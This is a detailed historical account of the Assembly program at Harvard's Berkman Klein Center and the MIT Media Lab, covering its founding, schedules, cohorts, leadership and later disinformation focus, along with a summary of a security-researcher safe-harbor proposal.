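# Assembly at the Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab: founding, format and leadership from 2017

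## How Assembly began

Assembly was a roughly four-month program at Harvard University in which working professionals studied a technology policy problem and then built projects to address it. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society, ran the program. The first cohort arrived in January 2017 and worked on digital security. The 2018 and 2019 cohorts worked on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence, with the MIT Media Lab as the Center's formal partner.

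The Center serves the whole university but has close ties to Harvard Law School, where several of its directors teach. Its staff write software as well as research papers, which made it well suited to a program for developers. It was called the Berkman Center until the summer of 2016, when it took its present name following a $15 million gift from Michael Klein, a graduate of the law school (Berkman Klein Center, *News*, 5 July 2016). Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, co-founded the Center and was one of its faculty directors when Assembly began.

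The MIT Media Lab is a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge. Its researchers build new technology and study how people live with it. Joi Ito, its director in 2016 and 2017, taught Assembly's first course with Zittrain.

### An idea for a long hackathon

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report* (2017), Assembly grew out of Zittrain's "vision for a multi-month hack-a-thon", and John Palfrey, another faculty director, advised the program. A hackathon is an event, usually lasting a day or a weekend, at which programmers meet and quickly build working software. Spreading one over months gives participants time to learn a subject before they build, and the plan for Assembly put three weeks of teaching before twelve weeks of development. On the program's first website, the organizers called those twelve weeks a "collaborative sprint", a phrase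 that reflects the original hackathon idea.

This brief account of the origin comes from a passage on what individual professors had contributed to the Center that year. It was written after the pilot had run and does not date Zittrain's idea. It is good evidence of whom the Center credited, but much weaker evidence of how the idea took shape or who else contributed to it. Harvard Law School's faculty profile, *Jonathan L. Zittrain*, also credits him with establishing Assembly, but it is not an independent source because it too comes from Harvard. Palfrey's part is even less clear. A year earlier, the Center had named someone else, Jordi Weinstock, as the project's adviser. Palfrey may have become involved later, or the earlier entry may have listed only the people doing the daily work.

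According to the Berkman Center's *Annual Report* (2016), the organizers spent the 2015–16 academic year planning the project through workshops, informal lunches and conversations with companies, government officials, academics and civil society groups. The Ford Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported this phase, and the World Economic Forum collaborated on it. Zittrain led the project with five colleagues, all staff, fellows or affiliates of the Center.

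Zittrain was already leading a Center project with the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the former counterterrorism official Matt Olsen, which brought security experts and members of the intelligence community together to debate encryption and surveillance. Three of Assembly's organizers also worked on that project. This overlap makes digital security an unsurprising first subject for Assembly, though it does not prove that Assembly grew out of the earlier project. The earlier project had produced discussion and a widely read report, and Assembly was to add people who could write code.

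The cost of the pilot is unknown. The Berkman Center named the two foundations in its entry on Assembly but gave no amounts. The Hewlett Foundation's *Harvard University* (2016), a grant record, lists an award of $453,000 to the Center on 22 March 2016, for twelve months of work on cybersecurity and on using data for the public good. The timing fits, but the wording of the grant suits two other projects at least as well as it suits Assembly. Hewlett also paid for the security discussions that Zittrain led, and the Center had a separate data-sharing project with Hewlett's name in its title. It is also unclear whether Klein's money paid for the pilot. The Center offered Assembly as an example of the links between computer science, engineering, law and policy that it hoped to build after the gift, but this statement of purpose does not show that the gift funded Assembly.

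Most of what the organizers published has the same limit. Annual reports and announcements are reliable enough on dates, who held which role and what the organizers meant to do, because the people who wrote them were running the program at the time. But they do not cover internal decisions, such as why security was chosen over other subjects, who first approached Ito, and what the funders asked for in return.

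### From the first website to the first class

Assembly had a website by 16 May 2016, when De Martin (2016) posted its address and a few lines of its text to a mailing list at the Politecnico di Torino, an Italian technical university. The organizers were then calling the program "Berkman Assembly" and had already settled its length and the question for the pilot.

The Berkman Center gave May 2016 for both the official launch and the call for applications, but the Berkman Klein Center dated its news item on the call 1 July. Both dates are probably right, and the Center advertised in July a program that it had opened on a separate website in May. The July item, *The Berkman Klein Assembly Pilot Program 2017* (2016), invited developers and technology professionals to a program running from January to May 2017. It described the format as experimental, said that the first cohort would help to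 shape later rounds, and named Zittrain and Ito as the two teachers of the course.

The Center's staff wrote its 2015–16 report shortly before the July renaming, and the report's entry on Assembly doesn't mention Ito or MIT. Ito may therefore have joined the project around midsummer, but an omission from a one-paragraph entry is weak evidence for that.

The July page's present wording may not be what applicants read, since someone edited it after the deadline to mark applications as closed. But Cantrell named both Zittrain and Ito in a recruiting email, sent for Assembly to a mailing list on technology and political freedom while applications were still open. The Center gave the deadline as Monday, 26 July 2016, but that Monday was the 25th, the date Cantrell gave.

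On 12 December 2016, the Center named seventeen participants in *Announcing the Berkman Klein Assembly 2017 Cohort* (2016) and set the start for 3 January 2017. In their syllabus, *Internet & Society*, Zittrain and Ito (2017) scheduled the course to start the same day, with classes at Harvard Law School every weekday through 13 January. The Center later confirmed that the pilot had begun that month and run its full fifteen weeks.

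### A question for engineers and lawyers

The one question the organizers gave the first cohort was how to get past a world in which nearly every computing device and network is insecure. Answering it requires both technical and policy work, which fits the organizers' description of the program's area as the intersection of "code and policy".

Cybersecurity is partly an engineering problem. Software has flaws that intruders exploit and programmers can find and repair, but whether anyone does so depends heavily on rules and incentives. A company that pays nothing when its insecure product harms a customer has less reason to spend money on security. A government agency that discovers a flaw may tell the manufacturer, or it may keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, and the United States has a formal procedure for making that choice. Police may want a way into encrypted phones that engineers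 believe would help criminals. The security group that Zittrain was already leading at the Center had all of these disputes on its agenda.

The course took a similar approach to a wider range of subjects. Zittrain and Ito assigned C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture "The Two Cultures", on the gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals, for the first day. On the second day they were to debate whether the technical standards for web browsers should include hooks for digital rights management, the locks that stop people copying films and music. Engineers write those standards, but the choice affects what users can lawfully do with their own machines. For the final assignment, students could respond to a current internet problem with a policy recommendation, a project proposal or code, which the teachers treated as alternative solutions to the same kind of problem.

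One later paper came out of this mixture. Thyla van der Merwe, a member of the first cohort and a doctoral student in cyber security at Royal Holloway, University of London, met a co-author in the January class, where they found they shared an interest in legal obstacles to security work. *Coming in from the Cold*, a notice of their paper on the legal research blog beSpacific, summarizes the proposal, which concerns two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes unauthorized access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who probes a product for flaws can face legal trouble under either.

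Van der Merwe and the co-author proposed a safe harbor, a legal exemption for anyone who follows a set procedure. Researchers would communicate with the manufacturer through a fixed protocol based on responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately before making it public. In return, they would be protected from legal consequences under the two laws and gain more control over when to publish. The proposal would remove a reason for skilled people to leave flaws alone. Recognizing that reason took some knowledge of both security research and the statutes.

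### Whether the pilot was a joint program

The 2017 pilot was a Berkman Klein program that included a jointly taught course. The Media Lab became a partner in the whole program only in the next round. Some evidence seems to contradict this, and Ito's involvement from the start makes it easy to mistake the pilot for a joint program.

In July 2016 the Berkman Klein Center advertised the pilot as its own and listed Ito as a co-teacher. It presented the program as its own again in December, in an announcement that mentioned MIT only as the affiliation of some participants. Cantrell gave Ito a larger role, telling prospective applicants that Zittrain and Ito "will be leading the Assembly", though the same email introduced it as a program that Harvard was launching. As a recruiter, Cantrell had good reason to feature two well-known names. The Berkman Klein Center's report for 2016–17 named Zittrain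 and six colleagues as the pilot's leaders and listed Ito as a teacher of the course.

The best evidence for a joint pilot comes from MIT. In January 2017, several foundations and donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund to support work at both institutions. MIT's news office wrote in *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* that the Center was "currently collaborating with the Media Lab" on Assembly. This statement deserves some weight because it came from one of the two parties while the pilot was under way.

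But the remark about collaboration is not enough to conclude that the Media Lab co-hosted the pilot. The rest of the sentence follows the description on Assembly's website almost word for word, so the writer was probably working from the Center's text and added the remark. The article was meant to introduce the two institutions as partners, and mentioning an existing joint project helped make that case. Harvard Law School left Assembly out of its version of the announcement. The remark was true in a narrower sense, since Ito was teaching the cohort at Harvard that week.

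The course was a joint effort. In a *Harvard Law Today* article quoted on the program's press page (Assembly, 2019), Tiffany Lin, one of the program's organizers, and Amy Zhang, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote that the law school and the Media Lab had collaborated for the first time to host the January class. The syllabus supports their account, listing a research associate on the Harvard side and an editor at the Media Lab as contacts for questions about the readings. Graduate students from Harvard and MIT took the class alongside the cohort, but the twelve weeks of development that followed were for the cohort alone. Assembly's later account of 2017 likewise describes the co-taught class as one part of the four-month program.

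The formal partnership followed within months. On an undated page about its planned AI work with the Media Lab, the Berkman Klein Center listed an AI theme for the 2018 Assembly among the first joint activities. If the Center published the page with the Fund's announcement in January, the writer at MIT may have known of the coming partnership and mistakenly applied it to the pilot, but that is a guess. The call for the second cohort, *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!*, published on 20 June 2017, is stronger evidence that the partnership came after the pilot. In it, the Center wrote that after the pilot it and the Media Lab "have combined forces" to support a second round, which suggests that they had not hosted the first one together. In its report for 2016–17, the Center also used the future tense when it wrote that the Media Lab would co-host the program in 2018.

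The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* has the subtitle "At the Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab", which the announcement of the first cohort had lacked. For 2017–18, the Center expected Ito to continue teaching with Zittrain, work on the AI research that the two institutions now shared, and join Harvard Law School as a visiting professor of practice.

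## The format in schedules, course materials and annual reports

The Berkman Klein Center had advertised the 2017 pilot as three weeks of teaching and twelve of development. Its *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* later described the same fifteen weeks as two weeks of classes, a one-week design sprint and twelve weeks of development. A design sprint is a short, structured exercise in which participants define problems, propose projects and form teams.

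The simplest explanation is that the sprint took the third week of the advertised course. It is less clear when the organizers decided this. The Berkman Klein Center still promised three weeks of teaching when it named the cohort in December 2016, and the summary at the front of its annual report also has the three-week figure. Staff may have thought of the sprint as part of the course.

In their article for Harvard Law School, Lin and Zhang counted nine days of classes, which fits the two-week figure because the first week of classes began on a Tuesday. The syllabus, Harvard Law School's *Internet & Society* (2017), gives each day a 90-minute morning session and a 75-minute afternoon session, a little under 25 hours in total. The end date is less certain. Fifteen unbroken weeks from 3 January would have finished in mid-April, but the Center had advertised a program running until May, so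 there may have been a break.

### The January course

The course was titled "Internet & Society: The Technologies and Politics of Control". The Center's call had promised material on emerging problems in digital security, but Zittrain and Ito taught a much broader survey of internet law and policy to law students, Media Lab students, people from the Center and the cohort's technology professionals. The class covered the European "right to be forgotten" in search results, copyright, cryptocurrency, government surveillance through private companies, net neutrality, online harassment and false news, free and proprietary software, and the governance of AI. Schneier came to discuss surveillance with John DeLong, a former director of compliance at the National Security Agency. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, appeared by video on the last day.

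Zittrain and Ito wanted students to learn from past conflicts what each side had been trying to achieve and what methods it had used. In the copyright wars, for example, copyright holders sued network providers, software makers and individual users, and tried to use technology to make files harder to share. The readings also covered iTunes and streaming, which gave listeners a convenient legal alternative. The teachers asked whether either side had won or the fight had faded away.

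To connect such different subjects, they used a model by Lawrence Lessig, another Harvard law professor, in which laws, norms, markets and architecture all regulate behavior. Laws work through the threat of punishment, norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. Architecture is how something is built, which makes some actions easy and others impossible. On the internet, much of the architecture is software.

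For the eighth day, Zittrain and Ito assigned a news report on an October 2016 attack in which hackers took over large numbers of internet-connected cameras and other household devices. The hackers used them to flood with traffic a company that helps browsers find websites, which made several major sites unreachable. Zittrain and Ito also assigned an article on the poor security of such devices by J. M. Porup, a journalist and member of the cohort.

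A law could ban devices that ship with a shared default password, or make manufacturers pay for the damage. Market pressure is weak because people who buy cheap cameras have little reason to pay more for a safer model when it is someone else's website that goes down. Norms might help if engineers came to see shipping such a device as bad practice, though few buyers would notice. Changing the architecture is the most direct remedy, since a device that makes its owner set a new password before going online is much harder to take over in bulk. But the manufacturer has to pay for that change, and may not bother unless a law or its customers demand it.

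Zittrain added a contrast between owned and unowned technology. Owned technology is proprietary and locked down so that outsiders cannot change it, while anyone may change unowned technology. Most products fall somewhere between the two, and neither end is plainly better for security. One assigned article covered Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in free encryption software that a large share of websites used. Anyone could have read the code and found the flaw, but no single company was responsible for looking. A company that makes a locked-down camera can be regulated or sued, but if it goes out of business, nobody else can easily repair its cameras.

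The organizers put teaching first partly because they expected the projects to come out of it. The Center wrote in the call that the cohort would work on a problem participants had identified during the course. Ito also hoped to change how engineers and lawyers saw each other's work. He said engineers tend to think of law as "predetermined and fixed", although people argue over it and change it, while lawyers treat software as something to take or leave, although programmers can easily reshape it.

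This is plausible, and the participants Lin and Zhang quoted were enthusiastic. Nomi Conway, a product manager at the payments company Square, said that the mix of people had forced the class to think through problems from new perspectives. But Lin helped to run the program, and a few approving remarks from its first weeks are poor evidence of how much anyone learned, as is the timetable. Testing the claim would require something like the students' final papers, or a comparison with engineers who had started building straight away.

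### Teams and advisers

The Center's report gives little detail on the design sprint. It describes the cohort splitting into project groups during the development period but not how people chose their groups, though forming teams is a normal part of a sprint. The Center had planned for a smaller cohort that would choose a single project together. The pilot instead produced six projects, so the organizers had changed the format considerably by the time building began.

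An advisory board of senior people from universities and industry gave the teams guidance "on a bi-weekly basis". The board members were busy outsiders, so this is far more likely to mean every two weeks than twice a week. That would have allowed about six rounds of comments in twelve weeks, often enough for a team to drop a bad idea and still have time to build something else. The Center described the board's role as guidance, which suggests that the teams made their own decisions. Teams could also consult other people affiliated with the project.

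### A safe harbor for security researchers

Thyla van der Merwe's safe harbor proposal did not follow the usual format. Co-author Daniel Etcovitch was a Harvard law student from the January class and not a member of the cohort, so their partnership did not come from the sprint. They finished the paper shortly after the program ended, and the Center published it in June 2018 as one of the pilot's six projects. The paper is good evidence that the mixed class could start a collaboration, but much weaker evidence of what a team could complete in twelve weeks.

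In *Coming in from the Cold* (2018), Etcovitch and van der Merwe argued that the threat of legal action discourages useful research even though courts rarely convict researchers. Some courts had read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly enough to cover breaking a website's terms of service. In 2008, MIT students found a flaw in the Boston transit authority's fare card and planned to present it at DEFCON, a hacker conference. The authority won a temporary restraining order that stopped the talk. The students never faced charges under the act, and the court later refused to extend the order, but by then they had missed the conference.

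Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a similar effect, because it generally applies regardless of a person's purpose. In 2005, the computer scientist Edward Felten found that Sony music CDs were installing software that left computers open to attack. Fearing this law, he withheld the finding until another researcher published it. Etcovitch and van der Merwe also cited a 2016 survey in which 60% of security researchers named the threat of legal action as a deterrent to working with manufacturers on disclosure.

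Under their proposal, a researcher would have two days after confirming a flaw to alert the manufacturer, and would then send a report with the information needed to find and fix it. The two sides would rate the flaw's severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The researcher would supply the part of the score that concerns the flaw itself, and the manufacturer would supply the parts that depend on current conditions and on how customers use the product. Each would commit to its numbers before seeing the other's.

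The secrecy matters because a manufacturer that saw the researcher's part of the score could inflate its own to delay publication. The score sets how long the researcher must wait before publishing: 35 days for a low-severity flaw, 62 for medium, 76 for high and 90 for critical. If the two sides could not agree, a neutral third party would score the flaw, and a side that had exaggerated would lose its say in the result.

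At the end of the period, the researcher could publish even if the manufacturer had fixed nothing. Some companies already promised not to sue researchers who gave them a "reasonable" time to respond, but they left that time undefined, which kept it under their control. The proposal would take this control away. A manufacturer that sued anyway and lost to the safe harbor defense would have to pay the researcher's legal fees.

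One objection is that a legal delay on publication violates the First Amendment. Etcovitch and van der Merwe replied that nobody would have to wait. A researcher who published at once would lose the safe harbor but be no worse off than under existing law. This seems a good answer to the constitutional point, but the schedule sets the longest wait for the most dangerous flaws. If criminals already know of such a flaw, users could go three months without a warning. Under the paper's proposal, the two parties would decide whether to issue a warning early.

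Etcovitch and van der Merwe doubted that Congress would act. They suggested, as a partial substitute for legislation, that the Justice Department could tell prosecutors not to charge compliant researchers, though this would not stop private lawsuits. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the department has changed its charging policy. But *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) still listed both that act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act among the risks that researchers face. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported that Latvia's defense ministry opened a consultation in July 2026 on giving researchers express legal permission to probe certain systems. These developments don't show that the Assembly paper had any influence, since other people had proposed safe harbors before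 it.

### The 2018 and 2019 schedules

After the pilot, the organizers kept the twelve weeks of development and rearranged the teaching and team-building around them.

| Year | Start | Teaching and team-building | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 January | Two-week course and one-week design sprint | Twelve weeks |
| 2018 | 22 January | One or two weeks of design work, and a spring course | Twelve weeks |
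| 2019 | 11 March | Two weeks of team-building, ideas and learning, full-time | Twelve weeks, half-time |

Sources differ on the length of the 2018 design stage. Before the program started, the Berkman Klein Center announced a two-week design and team-building session, but its *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* describes a "week-long design-thinking exercise". That phrase is weak evidence that the stage lasted only one week, although an account written after the event would normally be more reliable than a plan. The exercise may have filled one week of a two-week session, and the Center had already given two different lengths for the pilot's course.

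The 2018 announcement put team-building before the course on AI ethics. Two weeks of team-building and twelve of development, starting on 22 January, would have lasted until the end of April, so the cohort probably took the spring course while building its projects. If so, the organizers had partly given up the idea that people should study a subject before choosing a project. However, the annual report lists the class first, so this is uncertain.

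The Berkman Klein Center's *Apply Now to Join Our Assembly Cohort in 2019!* asked participants to spend two weeks full-time in Cambridge and then work half-time for twelve weeks, the equivalent of eight full-time weeks in total. According to the center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort*, teams were to form, develop ideas and learn together in the first two weeks, before they built anything. The cohort seems to have followed this plan, since the center's April notice, *Assembly* (2019), says that the cohort had refined its project ideas and was in the early stages of development.

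The 320 hours are only what the organizers asked for, and participants may have worked much more or much less. The Center set no weekly hours in its call for the pilot, so the schedules don't show whether the 2019 cohort had a lighter load than the first.

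## Selection and leadership in application calls and rosters

Assembly recruited people who already had jobs, so its time commitment partly determined who could take part. For the 2017 pilot, the Berkman Klein Center wanted "mid-to-senior level practitioners", meaning developers and technology professionals from companies, government, civil society and universities. It did not ask for a particular degree or minimum years of experience. In the recruiting email, Cantrell asked more broadly for "creators and makers" and encouraged readers to forward the message to other groups.

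When the program moved to AI in 2018, the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab asked for a longer list of skills: machine learning and data scientists, app developers, program and product managers, interface designers, and communications strategists. The list resembled a staffing plan for small software teams and left out lawyers and policy specialists, which is odd for a program on governance. The organizers did not apply it strictly, however. Their cohort included Sarah Holland, a public policy manager from Google, and Gretchen Greene, an engineer who was also an attorney. In the 2019 call, the Berkman Klein Center added policy and law, entrepreneurship, and "other relevant skills", and dropped design.

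### What the 2019 cohort had to agree to

Applicants for 2019 had to submit basic information, short answers, and a resume with references. The Center's notice listed the schedule and desired skills but referred readers to Assembly's website for the rest. The fuller terms survive on two sites that advertise fellowships and grants, Opportunities for Africans and Opportunity Desk (*Berkman Klein Center & the MIT Media Lab’s Assembly Program 2019*, 2018). Both probably copied Assembly's page, since they agree on every term and the visa instructions on Opportunities for Africans still refer to the organizers as "we" in places. The terms are therefore credible, but the two listings do not independently confirm each other.

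Participants received a stipend of $2,500, or about $7.80 an hour for the 320 hours the organizers asked for. A stipend is not a wage, but the minimum wage in Massachusetts was $12 an hour. Participants whose employers kept paying their full salary lost no income, while freelancers could lose a lot because the program took up two full weeks and then half of every working week for three months. Everyone also had to be in Cambridge for the first two weeks and the last few days, and neither listing mentions money for travel or housing.

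The terms therefore favored people with generous employers, flexible academic jobs or savings over the self-employed, staff of small organizations and parents who could not leave home for two weeks. The option to work remotely for the middle twelve weeks helped, although the organizers said that attending in person "has shown to be most successful". The number of people the terms put off is unknown.

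Participants also had to sign a Contributor License Agreement, which allowed the organizers to release the participants' work under open-source licenses, so that anyone could use and change it. By signing, participants also confirmed that their employers had no rights to their Assembly work.

The last condition could be the hardest to meet. Many technology companies' contracts give the company rights to what its staff create, sometimes even in their own time. An engineer with such a contract would have needed a waiver before signing. The organizers had good reason to insist, because an employer that later claimed a team's code could stop others from using it. Some large companies evidently agreed, since two Google employees and a researcher from DeepMind, Google's sister company, joined the 2019 cohort.

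The organizers could not accept people traveling on B visas, which cover business trips and tourism, or under the visa waiver program. They offered to explore sponsoring J-1 exchange visas for applicants outside the United States.

The Center did not mention a stipend or license agreement in its calls for the first two cohorts. But it also left them out of its own 2019 notice, so the earlier cohorts may have had similar terms.

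### The size of each cohort

The Center's figures for the size of each cohort are inconsistent. The table compares the planned size, the announced size, the size given in the Center's annual reports, and the number of people with profiles on the program's website.

| Cohort | Planned | Announced | Annual report | Website profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7–10 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 2018 | 15–20 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
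| 2019 | No figure in the call | 17 | 19 | 17 |

The pilot was about twice the size the organizers had planned. The Berkman Klein Center's *2017 Assembly Fellowship* omits the profiles of two people named in the announcement, Jeff Dunn of Google and Peter Hong, a Harvard Business School student. One or both may have withdrawn from the program or asked for their profiles to be removed. The Berkman Klein Center wrote that sixteen members "participated", so sixteen is the better figure for the program itself.

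The Berkman Klein Center's 2018 announcement named twenty-one participants. One appeared only as "Francisco", directly above Daniel Pedraza, so it is easy to mistake the two for one person and count only twenty. They have separate profiles in the Center's *2018 Assembly Fellowship*. Aaron Plasek and Bogdana Rakova have none, which would explain why the Center reported nineteen members that year. Rakova appears on the same page as a mentor and so may have changed roles. *2018 Assembly Program*, another page on the program's website, still lists the original twenty-one.

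The Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020) gives the number of participants in 2019 as nineteen, which is probably wrong. The center named seventeen before the program began and gave the same number after the final presentations, in *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019). Its *2019 Assembly Fellowship* also has seventeen profiles. The staff may have carried over the previous year's nineteen by mistake.

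In its calls, cohort announcements and annual-report entries on Assembly, the Center did not give the number of applicants, the scoring rules or the names of the people who chose the participants, so it is not possible to work out how selective the program was. The 2018–19 report mentions eighty applicants for seventeen places, but these figures are for Techtopia, a separate program for Harvard students. Assembly also had seventeen participants that year, so the two are easy to confuse.

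### Where the participants came from

The following totals group the fifty-five announced participants by main affiliation. Where an announcement named no employer, the count uses the later profile.

| Main affiliation | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Universities and affiliated institutions | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Nonprofits and UN agencies | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Government and military | 0 | 1 | 2 |
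| Self-employed or no employer given | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are judgment calls. OpenAI counts as a nonprofit, which it was in early 2018, and *Harvard Business Review* counts as part of a university because a Harvard subsidiary publishes it. Reclassifying a few people would not change the overall pattern. Universities supplied 40% of the participants in a program advertised to working professionals, and companies supplied about 35%. Government was the least represented of the sectors the organizers had hoped to reach. Its three participants were Kasia Chmielinski of the U.S. Digital Service, the Navy SEAL officer Carl Governale, and Joseph Williams, an adviser to the governor of Washington State.

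According to the announcements, six of the seventeen people in the first cohort and six of the twenty-one in the second also worked, studied or held a fellowship at Harvard or MIT, the host institutions. One of the six in 2018 was Amy Zhang, the MIT doctoral student who had co-written the article on the January 2017 course. Only two people in the 2019 cohort had such a tie, or three counting a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard teaching hospital.

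The early figures do not prove favoritism, because a large share of the applicants may have been local. People in Cambridge were more likely to hear about the program and could take part without moving. The drop in 2019 is consistent with the option to work remotely, but it may only reflect who applied that year.

Some participants later became prominent in AI policy. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's strategy and communications director when he joined the 2018 cohort, co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher in the 2019 cohort, was the lead author of DeepMind's long 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants.

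Clark and Gabriel were both doing closely related work before they joined Assembly, according to their profiles, so it would be a mistake to credit the program with their careers. Clark handled policy at OpenAI, specialized in AI safety and governance, wrote a weekly newsletter on AI research, and helped to organize the AI Index, which tracks the field's progress. Gabriel was already studying how to align AI with human values. The organizers were looking for people like this, so it is unsurprising that some of them did well. A fair test of Assembly's effect would compare participants with similar applicants whom the organizers narrowly turned down, but nobody has published the records needed to do this.

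In its one direct claim about a career, the Berkman Klein Center wrote that a 2019 participant was moving into a full-time job as an ethicist at his company "based on his experiences in the program". This is better evidence than a name on a roster because it connects the program to a particular decision. But the Center did not name the person or the company, and it had an interest in reporting success.

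### Staff and advisers

According to the Berkman Klein Center's annual report, Zittrain led the pilot with six colleagues: senior adviser Jordi Weinstock, senior researcher David O'Brien, research associates Tiffany Lin and Samantha Bates, Center affiliate Shailin Thomas, and fellow Jack Cushman. O'Brien, Lin and Bates also worked on Zittrain's cybersecurity project.

The record of who ran Assembly is less complete for 2018 and 2019. The Berkman Klein Center named no staff in its annual-report entry on the 2018 program. By 2019 Hilary Ross was the project manager, according to Assembly's press page. After the 2019 program, the Center described Zittrain as the program's "co-lead". The other co-lead was presumably Ito, who taught the course on AI ethics with Zittrain and sat on the advisory board.

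It is harder to tell how much of the work the Media Lab did. In the 2019 call, the Center promised participants support from staff at both institutions but named no one at the Media Lab who ran the program day to day. Neha Narula, who directed the lab's Digital Currency Initiative, was on the advisory board, and two others from the lab, the professor Sandy Pentland and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, were mentors. The named project manager worked for Harvard, so the Center probably did most of the administration, though a short list of names is weak evidence.

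The pilot's advisory board had eight members, including Zittrain; Ito; Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser; Andy Ellis of the internet company Akamai; and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. John Palfrey, whom the Center credited with advising Assembly, was listed as a mentor, so the credit may refer to his mentoring of the teams.

The website lists the same thirteen board members for 2018 and 2019, but the 2018 list is probably unreliable. It includes Josh Joseph, who was a participant that year and would have been advising his own cohort. It also omits the computer scientist Margo Seltzer, a member of the first board, although the Berkman Klein Center named Seltzer among the Harvard professors whom Assembly brought together in 2017–18. Most likely, someone copied the 2019 list onto the 2018 page.

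Assembly filled some of these roles with former participants. Joseph later joined the board, as did Nathan Freitas and Rachel Kalmar, both from the first cohort. J. M. Porup, also from the first cohort, became a mentor. Sarah Newman, an artist and researcher from the 2018 cohort, later helped design the fellowships that succeeded the program.

### The end of the partnership with MIT

The Berkman Klein Center announced on 14 August 2019 that it would host the next round alone. *Apply for the 2020 Assembly* (2019) says that the center developed the fellowship with the MIT Media Lab but that "this year, it is hosted by the Berkman Klein Center". The words "this year" did not rule out the Media Lab's return, but it did not return.

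The date is fairly certain, because the Berkman Klein Center lists both the call for applications and the announcement of the new program under 14 August. The organizers could have changed the wording of the web page later, but an email the Center sent while applications were open contains the same statement.

Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab and as an MIT professor on 7 September 2019. The *New Yorker* had revealed the night before that the lab had raised more money through the financier Jeffrey Epstein than it had admitted, and had tried to hide this, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Epstein had died in jail the previous month while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. MIT's president ordered an independent investigation. Ito had already apologized publicly on 15 August for his relationship with Epstein, who had also invested in Ito's private funds, according to ArtAsiaPacific's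 *MIT Media Lab Director Resigns Over Epstein Ties* (2019).

The Center's announcement came one day before the apology and more than three weeks before the resignation, so the resignation cannot have caused the change of host. Concern about Epstein may still have played a part, because his case had been in the news since his arrest in July. But the Center's plans for the program could also explain the change. It had said in July that the 2020 program would be about disinformation, and it was combining Assembly with two programs of its own. The Center gave no reason for the Media Lab's absence when it announced the new program, and the timing alone does not establish one.

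The separation was complete by the next round. The advisory board listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *2020 Assembly Fellowship* does not include Ito or anyone with a listed MIT affiliation. In its report for 2018–19, the Center called Ito a "then-affiliate", so his formal connection with the Center had also ended.

### The disinformation program and its successor

The new program was called Assembly: Disinformation. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) presented it as the "evolution" of Assembly, Techtopia and the Berklett Cybersecurity project, the security discussions Zittrain had led since 2015. Its three tracks correspond closely to those programs.

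The Assembly Forum brought together senior people from internet platforms, government, universities and civil society. They often met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Assembly Student Fellowship took over from Techtopia. The Assembly Fellowship continued the original program for professionals. Its teams still built projects over about four months, but the Center now described it as non-residential.

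The fourth cohort of professionals began on 24 February 2020, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2020 Assembly Fellowship Cohort* (2020). Of the seventeen people with profiles on the program's website, six worked at Google or its subsidiary YouTube. Another, Brian Scully, led the Department of Homeland Security's task force on foreign influence. The organizers called the cohort "competitively-selected" and said that fellows took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. This mattered more once the program's subject was disinformation, because several fellows worked for the platforms where it spread.

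Zittrain still led the program, and several of the earlier staff stayed. On the new program's website, the Berkman Klein Center listed Ross as head of both fellowships and O'Brien as head of the Forum. The AI Fund announced in 2017 paid for at least part of the work, though the Media Lab was no longer a partner and the theme was no longer AI.

In 2020–21, the organizers switched from recruiting individuals to inviting teams from the previous four years whose projects were still active and funded, according to the Berkman Klein Center's fellowship website. The fellows presented their work on disinformation, privacy and ethical AI at a final showcase on 17 May 2021.

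The Center then closed Assembly after five years and moved on to the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year project that also brought together people from different sectors to build prototypes. In July 2021, the Knight Foundation announced a $2 million grant for the institute, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center Receives $2 Million From Knight Foundation*.

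## Assembly in the AI ethics debate of 2017 to 2019

Assembly turned from security to AI because its organizers had joined a larger effort with funding for the subject. On 10 January 2017, a week after the pilot cohort's first class, a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, or AI Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists pledges totaling $27 million. LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, each promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each.

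The MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center became the fund's two "anchor institutions", and their joint work under it became the AI Initiative. The activities the donors promised to support included an AI theme for the 2018 Assembly. The fund had therefore planned the change from security to AI before the pilot's teams had built anything, so the change cannot have been a response to how their projects turned out.

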